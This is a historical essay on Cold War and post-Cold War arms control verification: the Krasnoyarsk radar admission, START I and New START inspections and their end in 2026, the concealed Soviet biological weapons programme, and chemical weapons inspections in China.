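On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze addressed the Supreme Soviet, the smaller working parliament that the new Congress of People's Deputies had chosen. His speech was the first such report on foreign policy in more than fifty years. He told the deputies that while the government had been fighting to preserve the ABM Treaty, it had been building a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" that openly violated the treaty.

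He said the leadership had needed four years to learn "the whole truth and the whole history about the station", and implied that the military had misled it. He complained that nobody had asked who decided to build the station or why the country was spending millions of roubles on it. In the same speech he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan as a decision made behind the backs of the party and the people. He said that he and Gorbachev had learned of the invasion from radio and newspaper reports.

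Shevardnadze's claim about the four years is doubtful. Hoffman points out that he had signed the memorandum of November 1987. That document does not explicitly concede a violation, and Kataev's note may never have reached him. But Karpov, who worked for him, had admitted to Burns in August 1988 that the radar was in the wrong place. Shevardnadze must have known the essential facts for at least a year before he spoke, and probably longer. His admission was true about the radar but misleading about the cover-up, which had continued under Gorbachev and Shevardnadze himself.

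### Pressure, rivalry and glasnost

American pressure explains the demolition fairly well. Each new Soviet offer came after Washington had rejected or ignored the last one, and senior Soviet ministers had named dismantling as a last resort sixteen months before the contested elections of March 1989. Washington's refusal to conclude START mattered more as Gorbachev grew keener to finish it. He also wanted to protect the ABM Treaty, and American supporters of SDI were using the radar as an argument against the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed after the speech that this argument had vanished, "as Shevardnadze no doubt intended".

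Pressure is a weaker explanation for the public admission. Washington had demanded that the radar come down, but the records of the 1988 talks do not show it demanding a confession. The Soviet government could have demolished the station and still claimed it was for space research. The satellite evidence did not force the admission either, because Moscow had kept denying the violation despite that evidence since 1983.

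Shevardnadze had his own reasons to admit the violation. Critics, apparently in the military, had complained that dismantling the radar ignored Soviet interests. He answered by telling the deputies that the decision would save the ABM Treaty, clear the way for START, and give Moscow the "legal and moral right" to demand an answer about the radars in Greenland and England. By blaming the original choice on secret decision-making, he also strengthened the case for letting parliament and the foreign ministry examine military projects.

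The rivalry was real, since Ustinov and the General Staff had chosen the site. But it was not simply a conflict between honest diplomats and deceitful generals. Foreign ministry officials had defended the space-tracking story for years, and Yazov had signed the same proposal for conditional dismantling as Shevardnadze.

Glasnost contributed most to the admission itself. Shevardnadze argued in his *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989) that foreign policy could be effective only if its principles also governed policy at home. He now had an elected parliament to address, which had not existed when Kataev wrote his note in December 1986, and it suited him to tell the truth about an old military decision.

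Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official under Reagan, denied that the confession was a benefit of glasnost. In *U.S. Illusions Shattered in Snows of Kranoyarsk*, he called the story about four years of fact-finding "preposterous" and argued that Moscow would never have sorted out the facts without concerted American pressure. He also accused many American arms control experts of excusing or playing down the violation. This was unfair to several of them. Krepon writes that Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, had twice testified to Congress that the radar was a violation, and that others on Gaffney's list had criticised it in print. The accusation fits Downey better, given what his group announced in 1987.

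Dismantling began only in May 1990, according to an American source in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. Gaffney had warned that one confession was no reason to trust Moscow about other suspected violations. He was right, because the Soviet Union was still hiding a germ weapons programme.

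## START and New START: inspections before and after Russia closed again

The Soviet Union and the United States signed START I on 31 July 1991, after Moscow removed a major obstacle by giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving some of its strategic missiles in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The treaty came into force only in December 1994, after all three had agreed to give them up.

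Russia began admitting START inspectors in its most open years. It was still admitting American inspectors in early 2020, two decades after Vladimir Putin first became president. By then, the government controlled national television and serious opponents could no longer compete for power. If inspections had depended on political openness, they should have ended well before 2020.

### Trials before the signing

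At Jackson Hole in September 1989, Baker and Shevardnadze agreed to try out some verification measures while START was still under negotiation. In 1990 American and Soviet officers practised inspecting some of each other's bombers and missiles, including counting the warheads on a missile. The two sides also exchanged data early, and the treaty's database began with figures for September 1990, almost a year before the signing.

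Inspectors had gained little experience with warheads under the INF Treaty, and the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk had shown that technical details were awkward to settle after a treaty came into force. By the time of these trials, Soviet citizens had already voted in contested elections, so START I, unlike the INF Treaty, resulted from the political opening as well as the change in leadership.

### Counting weapons that stay in service

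Unlike the INF Treaty, which banned all the missiles it covered, START I let each side keep thousands of warheads on missiles, submarines and bombers in service. The Americans therefore had to know how many missiles Russia should have and be able to tell one from another. Inspectors also had to work at bases whose missiles were ready for use against their own country.

START set up a large database, required notifications whenever weapons moved or changed status, and allowed twelve types of on-site inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Inspectors first visited every declared facility to check the opening figures. After that, each side could make 28 short-notice visits a year: fifteen to check updated data or visit "suspect sites", ten to count warheads, and three to confirm that former sites had not returned to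 use. The suspect sites were a few places that the two governments had listed in the database, so this was still much less than the right to search anywhere, which Washington had stopped demanding in 1987.

Mobile missiles needed the most elaborate rules. The Soviet Union had the SS-25, which moved by road, and the SS-24, which carried ten warheads and could move by rail. American analysts worried that the Soviet Union might hide spare missiles and add them to its force in a crisis. START I therefore limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles, 250 spare mobile missiles and 110 spare launchers.

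An SS-25 was under some form of monitoring throughout its life. American inspectors counted it as it left the Votkinsk plant, and its serial number went into a database. Russia had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving the launcher and missile to another site, and report their arrival within 48 hours. When missiles returned to base from an exercise, inspectors could check their serial numbers against the database. At the end of the missile's service, Russia had to destroy it by an agreed procedure. A secretly built missile would not be in the database, so mixing it with the declared ones was risky. The Congressional Research Service concedes that a determined government could still have hidden some missiles elsewhere, at greater cost.

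Almost all of these burdens fell on the Soviet Union, because the United States had never deployed a mobile intercontinental missile. To persuade the Soviets to accept factory monitoring, the United States classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it kept every Peacekeeper in a silo. This allowed Soviet inspectors to monitor an American plant too.

### Missile test data

START I also gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Telemetry shows how much a missile weighs at launch, how long its engines burn and how often it manoeuvres to release a warhead. The number of manoeuvres mattered because the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. If a missile made ten of these manoeuvres in a test, the other side knew it could carry ten warheads.

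The SALT II treaty of 1979 had forbidden each side to conceal telemetry that the other needed for verification, but the country running the test decided which data the other side needed. The Soviet Union encrypted some of its test data, and Egel and Vaynman (2021) count this as a violation in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. START I removed the testing country's discretion by requiring it, on almost every test flight, to broadcast all its measurements without encrypting or jamming them, and then hand over the tapes with the information needed to read them.

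In 1951 the CIA wanted to keep performance data from any inspector. Forty years later both governments agreed to give each other a technical record of their missile tests. This went well beyond counting weapons. It also gave each side less reason to assume the worst about the other's new missiles, a benefit that none of the treaty's limits required.

### Sixteen months without inspectors

START I expired on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia still had the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which capped deployed warheads at 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it contained no verification rules and did not define which warheads counted. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told the Senate that detailed verification was unnecessary because neither side had an interest in evading the terms. Inspections therefore stopped when START I expired, and the Americans left Votkinsk after more than twenty years.

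President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. American inspectors returned to Russia on 13 April 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

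The new rules were simpler in most respects, though stricter in two.

| Subject | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a missile | A fixed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year, ten of which could combine two tasks |
| Missile test data | Almost every test flight | Up to five launches a year |
| Missile factories | Resident inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
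| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All missiles and heavy bombers |
| Mobile missile exercises | Notice, with a right to inspect afterwards | No notice and no special inspection |

Both governments wanted to save money and interrupt their forces less often. They also needed less checking. American inspectors had counted Russian missiles for fifteen years, and Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens under the Soviet Union. The number of Russian sites open to inspection had fallen from 60 to about 34, so 18 visits covered a larger share of them. Data from missile tests had become less important because New START did not limit the weight a missile could carry or assign a set number of warheads to each missile type. Defence Secretary Robert Gates said that the United States did not need the data to verify the treaty.

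Some of the simplification came from Russian resistance. Russia argued that sharing test data was unfair, since it was testing new missiles while the United States was only firing old ones. The compromise allowed exchanges on up to five launches a year, but the two sides exchanged data only once a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia also pressed for looser rules on mobile missiles and would not let monitors return to Votkinsk. The Votkinsk refusal is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks, because the Bush administration had already agreed to end the monitoring there, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out.

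Critics thought Washington had given up too much. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argued that New START dropped START I's best provisions, including factory monitoring, full test data and counting rules based on what a missile could carry. He has a good case on the counting rules. A missile able to carry ten warheads counted as ten under START I even if it held four, whereas under New START it counted as four, and its owner could later add six more. But the old rule often gave only a maximum, while under New START each government learned how many warheads the other had actually deployed.

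### Checking a declared warhead number

Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. New START therefore required the host to declare each missile's warhead count before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose.

Suppose Russia's latest data update lists 30 missiles and 100 warheads at one base. An American team arrives at short notice for a Type One inspection, the treaty's term for a visit to a base with deployed weapons. Before the inspection begins, the Russian officers must state how many warheads are on each missile. They say that 20 missiles carry four warheads each and 10 carry two each, which matches the listed total of 100.

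The Americans then choose one missile, which the officers have listed as carrying two warheads, and the Russian crew opens its front end. The warheads are covered because their shape and construction are secret, but each must have its own cover so that the inspectors can count them. The declaration is confirmed if they count two covered objects and false if they count three. Under START I, the inspectors could confirm only that a missile held no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, so a missile assigned four would have passed with two, three or four.

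Inspecting one missile reveals little about the other 29, so the method depends on choosing it at random. If three of the 30 missiles carried an extra warhead, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of picking one. The treaty allowed ten such inspections a year. If a tenth of the missiles at every base were overloaded, ten inspections would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, or about 94 percent if a quarter were overloaded.

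In a force of 400 missiles, overloading a tenth of them by one warhead each would add 40 warheads, less than three percent of the treaty limit. Overloading a quarter would add 100. Inspectors would therefore probably catch a large violation within a year, but might miss a small one. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that the risk of detection could also deter a government from making false declarations.

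### Inspections while Russia closed

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reported that each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in the first year, and that together they exchanged about 1,800 notifications. These covered events such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator, called the first year "business-like, pragmatic, and productive". When one side announced an inspection, the other often announced its own within days.

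The State Department counted 328 inspections by the two countries before inspections stopped in 2020. The treaty allowed each side 18 a year, or 324 for both over nine years, so both governments used practically every visit allowed. By early 2023 they had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Russian politics became steadily more closed over the life of the two treaties. The government took control of the main independent television channel in 2001 and abolished direct elections of regional governors in 2004. From 2012 it required politically active organisations with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". None of this noticeably affected the inspections, and neither did the events of 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and the United States accused it of breaking the INF Treaty. In November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its new Avangard hypersonic weapon, a month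 before putting it into service.

The treaty's extension shows even more clearly that Russia was willing to accept inspections while repressing dissent at home. In January 2021 Russia and the United States agreed to extend New START for five years, which renewed the right of American officers to count warheads at Russian missile bases. The Russian parliament approved the extension on 27 January, ten days after police had arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the government's best-known critic, on his return to Moscow. He was imprisoned soon afterwards.

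However, Russia did not have to honour that right immediately, because the two governments had agreed to halt inspections in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not restarted them when they extended the treaty. They kept exchanging data and notifications, but no American inspector visited a Russian base under the extended treaty.

### How verification stopped

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and refused when the United States tried to restart inspections later that year. In August, according to NEWS.am, Russia blamed travel restrictions that the United States and its allies had imposed after the invasion, and complained that its inspectors did not have equal access. The two sides planned to discuss the problem in Egypt in November, but Russia called off the meeting, which suggests that travel was not the main difficulty.

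Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. NTI's *The End of New START* lists American support for Ukraine and "other hostile actions of the west" among his reasons. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases, and asked why Russia should let the same countries inspect its nuclear sites. The Soviet fear that inspectors would reveal targets had faded in the 1980s, but it became much more plausible after Ukrainian drones struck a bomber base.

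On 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding its data in March and its notifications in June, and by refusing Russian inspections. According to the U.S. State Department (2023), the United States continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under two separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. These agreements, made in Gorbachev's time, covered much less than New START but remained in use after its data exchanges and inspections had stopped.

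Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. By the end of 2024 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale. But Russia had been close to the limit on deployed warheads when it last supplied data, and the department thought Russia might have gone slightly over during parts of the year but could not determine whether it had. The department added that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it. Small violations are hard to detect even with inspectors, and harder with satellites alone.

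### No replacement

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits informally for a year after the treaty ended, but he did not offer to resume inspections. President Donald Trump first called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally answered, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reported that Trump wrote that day that the treaty was "badly negotiated" and "being grossly violated", and that he asked for a new, modernised one.

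A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, also reports Gottemoeller's warning to the Senate that Russia could move ahead quickly if both countries began adding warheads to their existing missiles. Smith had criticised New START's counting rules for this weakness. Inspectors had a chance of noticing such additions while the treaty was working, but now neither country has any inspectors to look for them.

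As of August 2026 the two governments were not negotiating a replacement, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

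### Habit or interest

Accepting inspections may have been a habit that Russia acquired in its open period and kept until relations with the West broke down. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. The teams that negotiated New START included former START I inspectors. New START took its opening data from START I, so it needed no new baseline inspections. Fifteen years of visits had also made the information at Russian bases less secret, and Moscow gave up much less by letting the Americans back in than it had by first admitting them.

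Russia resumed inspections in 2011 for its own reasons, not out of habit. The earlier inspections had ended completely, and Moscow could have left it there without breaking any agreement. Instead it negotiated a new treaty and accepted a demand that the two countries exchange the actual number of warheads on their missiles, which they had never done before. Russia's forces were ageing and would probably have shrunk anyway. The treaty kept limits on American forces and gave Russian officers access to American bases.

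In the 2010s, Russia admitted New START inspectors at the full rate while developing a missile that the United States said the INF Treaty banned. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, suggests that states without competing parties, independent organisations or free media may find cheating less risky than democracies do. That may well be true of Russia, but it still accepted inspectors where it wanted to keep the limits.

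It is also unclear whether growing repression at home ended the inspections. Russia's harshest censorship laws date from March 2022, only five months before it refused to resume the visits, but the timing fits the war equally well as a cause. Russia's stated reasons all concerned the war and its relations with the West. The two causes are also hard to separate, because a free press and real elections might have made it harder for the government to start or continue the war.

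Egel and Vaynman argue that governments can reach arms control agreements in bad times as well as good, provided each side sees a benefit, and that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change. This explains Russia's behavior better than habit or political opening alone. Soviet leaders came to see less need for secrecy in the 1980s, and their successors kept roughly that view even as Russia closed politically, until the war made access to the bases seem dangerous again.

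So a closed state can continue deep verification and can restart it after a break. But Russia might not have agreed to it without the earlier opening. Under New START, Medvedev and Putin only had to open classes of nuclear base that American inspectors had already visited under START I.

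## The biological weapons programme that stayed hidden

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad research institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, the same month that Shevardnadze admitted the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. Pasechnik told British officials that his institute belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons, but it was still working on them while American inspectors visited its missile bases.

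Gorbachev's government never admitted to the biological weapons programme. Anyone who credits glasnost with opening the missile bases to inspectors has to explain why the same leaders kept lying about biological weapons in the same years.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It began as a British proposal that also banned research and provided for on-site inspection. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Moscow declared on ratification that it had no biological weapons, and no one had the right to verify the claim.

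The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, so Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to get ahead. Soviet biologists also wanted money for genetic engineering, in which their country was behind, and offered the military new weapons in return.

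Even after 1969, the FBI and the US Army may have made matters worse by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. They stopped in mid-1971. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" but doubts that the operation affected the Soviet decision, because the Central Committee papers he saw never mention it and his interviews with former officials gave him no reason to think otherwise.

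### Size and disguise

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat ran some of them, and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran others. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest of its kind.

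The stockpiles still consisted of older strains without genetic modification. The aircraft that would have delivered them could not have reached the United States beyond Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets were in Europe and China, but the military's actual plans remain unknown. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most of the available information comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top.

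Slides presenting Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book on the history of the programme, published by the University of Maryland (2013), describe two layers of cover story at each Biopreparat institute. Local people were told that the institute did civilian work, which made up about 15 percent of its activity. Some employees were told that it also worked on defences against germ attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, only 30 people were cleared for offensive work, although one of the programme's senior scientists later said that only a child could have failed to guess its purpose. *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the Convention had entered into force, but did not print the two articles that contain the ban.

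The programme was nearly exposed in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade.

### What Gorbachev and Shevardnadze knew

By November 1986, the Politburo was discussing the programme, which its papers call "Special Problems". Governments were negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons at the time, and Soviet leaders expected it to bring foreign inspectors. According to the University of Maryland slides, they set an 18-month timetable for destroying the biological weapons stockpiles and the machinery that filled the weapons. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. Advanced research continued throughout.

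The prospect of inspection led the Soviet leadership to remove evidence but keep the rest of the programme. The military would have lost less than it seems, because the standby plants could have replaced the stocks.

Shevardnadze's ministry made one modest attempt at openness. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published the Central Committee papers on it. On 5 January 1990, the ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Defence Minister Yazov objected five days later, insisting that there had been no accident at the military site and that an exchange would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, by now a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate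 ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, one of them Vitaly Kataev, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose such information. Karpov and Kataev had both privately conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place, but they treated the secret of the biological weapons programme very differently.

On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest, based largely on Pasechnik's information. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry, wrote to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about the programme. Hoffman considers Zaikov's account very selective, and thinks officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. But Zaikov did tell Gorbachev that the programme existed.

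Two days after the letter, Shevardnadze took Secretary of State Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a town with a famous monastery and one of the Defence Ministry's biological weapons institutes. In the car, Baker handed him a paper on the programme. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. At the end of July, officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's formal reply, and on 1 August he was to tell Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze mentioned "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" and added that lying is always unproductive.

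His subordinates knew the denials were false. Biopreparat and defence industry officials drafted the written response to the May protest, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Karpov. By Alibek's account, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

Historians disagree about when Gorbachev learned of the programme. Leitenberg says the documents prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal offensive programme, and the University of Maryland slides list him among only four people who knew everything. Hoffman finds his role unclear before May 1990. The disagreement affects how to judge his first five years in power, but not his denials to President Bush, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and Baker, which came after Zaikov's letter. A summary of the history by CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre, says Gorbachev tried to end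 the programme but others thwarted him. The published evidence supports the narrower claim that the leadership ordered the military to destroy its stocks and the military was slow to obey.

### The visits of January 1991

Moscow offered access along with its denial. Shevardnadze's talking points for 1 August proposed visits to any biological facility named in the American paper and invited American scientists to work there. Soviet negotiators then spent months settling the length of the visits, the size of the team, the boundaries of each site and the vaccinations required.

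David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the British and American visits, explains in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that these talks gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare their stories. In January 1991 the joint team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts claimed that a set of milling machines was for grinding salt.

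The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. Their hosts had shown them real buildings and equipment, as Velikhov had at Krasnoyarsk in 1987, but Pasechnik had told this team what the equipment was for. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during the visits, defected in 1992 and confirmed the deception.

Moscow also demanded visits in return. Kelly believes this helped make the inspections acceptable to the directors of the secret institutes, but it let Soviet officials make accusations of their own. In December 1991 a Soviet team visiting American sites found derelict filling lines and old storage bunkers, left over from before 1969, and claimed that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

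### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In January 1992, the officials who had run the biological weapons programme advised the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, to continue it. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted that year that the offensive programme had existed, and in April he decreed its end. He also promised Washington and London that he would dismiss the officials, but he never did.

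That summer another defector reported that illegal work was continuing. In late August the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart that they were "very concerned", according to The Spectator (1993), which obtained the letter. In September the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Russia also promised access to military sites, on terms the three governments still had to negotiate.

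A Russian commission of inquiry visited the Leningrad institute in November. Kelly recalls that the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

| Date | Visiting side | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | United States and Britain | Four Biopreparat institutes |
| December 1991 | Soviet Union | Three American military sites and a vaccine contractor |
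| October 1993 and January 1994 | United States and Britain | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk |
| February and March 1994 | Russia | Two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, an American animal disease laboratory and a British vaccine packager |

The Western teams could visit only four sites in each round, so it mattered how a site was defined. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. Russian officials insisted on defining sites by their legal boundaries, and offered access to a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams saw large production halls in hardened buildings, germ test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. They concluded that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention after 1975, though Kelly concedes that they found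 no "smoking gun".

The process broke down over the military institutes. Russian negotiators wanted agreed definitions and procedures before any visits there, and asked to see American military medical laboratories abroad. Washington and London gave Russia a confidential account of their own former programmes in April 1994, and thought the Russian presentation that October fell far short. Yeltsin lost interest. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the dispute but got no answer, and the talks ended.

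The three main military institutes never let the inspectors in, even in the early 1990s, when Russia had competitive elections and a fairly free press and was preparing to admit START inspectors to its nuclear bases. Zilinskas reported in 2016 that the institutes were still closed to outsiders. After Putin came to power, senior Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

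### American opposition to routine inspection

Washington did not want routine inspections either. Coe and Vaynman cite Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that the United States turned down a system that would have opened Russian biodefence sites to regular visits and inspections on suspicion, "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". They date this opposition to 1991, when American officials already knew about Biopreparat.

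Drug companies had similar worries. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only in 1994, after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably had not compromised any secrets, but said the industry's hostile reaction contributed to later American policy.

From 1995 to 2001, the United States and other governments negotiated a verification protocol to the Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. According to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, diplomats had known that Washington disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well. That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over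 BWC verification*, describes widespread dismay among the other delegations. She also cites diplomats who said that the United States had left some sensitive biodefence work out of its annual declarations under the Convention.

American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. They had a point, since Kelly, who favoured verification, doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. But they also wanted to protect American laboratories, a concern similar to the Soviet military's old objection to inspectors.

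### Why this secret lasted

Missiles and radars are easier to see than germ weapons plants, which can look like any other factory from above. Satellites had found the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was still under construction. The United States and Britain had gathered a good deal of intelligence on the Soviet biological programme by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik's testimony persuaded their leaders to confront Gorbachev. Visibility cannot be the whole explanation for the programme's secrecy, though, because Moscow lied about Krasnoyarsk even after satellites had photographed it.

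Inspectors who got inside a biological site also had a harder job than missile inspectors. Inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a banned missile by measuring one stage, but a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine, which the Convention permits, or for a weapon. In 1992, a group of government experts called VEREX began studying ways to tell whether a state had agents in types and quantities that it could not justify. The answer depends partly on the purpose of the work, so the Soviet cover stories were useful because they gave officials a peaceful purpose to cite, although an explosive test chamber was difficult to explain as farming equipment.

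The teams in 1991 also had no honest Soviet account of the institutes to check, whereas INF inspectors arrived with a declared list of the missiles at a base. They had to judge what they saw against intelligence and what Pasechnik had told them. Without agreed rules, Soviet officials could bargain over every visit and make up reasons to refuse entry. Russian officials then used the procedures added in 1993 to restrict access further.

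The most important difference was probably how much damage a confession would do. Krasnoyarsk was one unfinished building, which Shevardnadze could blame on an earlier leadership, and giving it up cleared the way for START. The germ programme was still running under Gorbachev, and it violated the central ban of a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to write. Each new denial made a later admission more damaging to him personally. He was also losing control of the country and by late 1990 was relying on the military and the KGB, which had the most to hide.

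The United States put much less pressure on Gorbachev over biological weapons than it had over the Krasnoyarsk radar. American and British leaders and officials raised the germ programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but they did so in private because they didn't want to weaken him. The United States had held up START over the radar, but it signed the treaty in July 1991 with the dispute over biological weapons unresolved.

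## What China has let inspectors see

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, less than four years after its army killed large numbers of protesters in Beijing and the Communist Party ended talk of political reform. Inspectors have since visited the country more than 700 times under the Convention. China accepted these inspections without a political opening, and its government controls the press and allows no opposition party. But China has never published the number of its nuclear weapons or let foreigners inspect them.

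China was once hostile to arms control in general. In 1963 it denounced the limited test ban as a fraud by the nuclear powers. It began joining arms control bodies in the 1980s, when it was opening its economy and foreign governments were pressing it to accept common rules.

### Chemical plants and abandoned shells

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997. Its 193 parties must declare any chemical weapons they have and any industrial plants that make or use chemicals suitable for weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, then sends inspectors.

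China declared that it had destroyed all its chemical weapon facilities before it ratified the convention, according to *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Most of the inspectors' work has been in civilian industry. China's latest declaration covers 1,450 plant sites, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023). Of these, 1,390 were above the threshold for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total.

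The OPCW had carried out 260 inspections in China by June 2011, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), also from the ministry, gives a total of 710 by March 2025. The average rose from about 18 inspections a year before June 2011 to about 33 a year afterward, even though Chinese politics became more closed in the later period, especially after Xi Jinping took over the party in 2012.

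Some of these visits concern the huge numbers of chemical weapons that Japanese forces buried or dumped in China at the end of the Second World War, which the Convention obliges Japan to destroy. OPCW inspectors check what the recovery teams dig up and monitor the destruction. By September 2024, they had made 168 such inspections, and Japan had destroyed more than 105,000 of over 127,000 declared items (OPCW, 2024). Beijing has good reason to welcome these visits, since they keep attention on a cleanup for which Japan has missed four deadlines.

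Industry inspections are a better test of China's willingness, because inspectors in a working plant may see trade secrets. By April 2023 China had received 475 such inspections, more than any other country. Its foreign ministry has asked the OPCW not to add to the burden on industry and to spread inspections more evenly among countries.

At least one of the sites is military. In June 2019 OPCW staff made a technical visit to a small facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence, which belongs to the Chinese military's science academy. The Convention lets each party keep one such facility to make small quantities of chemical warfare agents, mainly for research on protection, but the party must declare it.

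Inspectors have visited only sites that China declared. The Convention also lets any party demand an inspection of a suspicious undeclared site in another country, but no government used this right in the first 25 years. The foreign ministry says that every inspection has confirmed Chinese compliance, but this can apply only to the declared sites. American officials have declined to certify China's compliance. They cite Chinese research on drugs that could incapacitate people, a concern that routine factory visits cannot settle.

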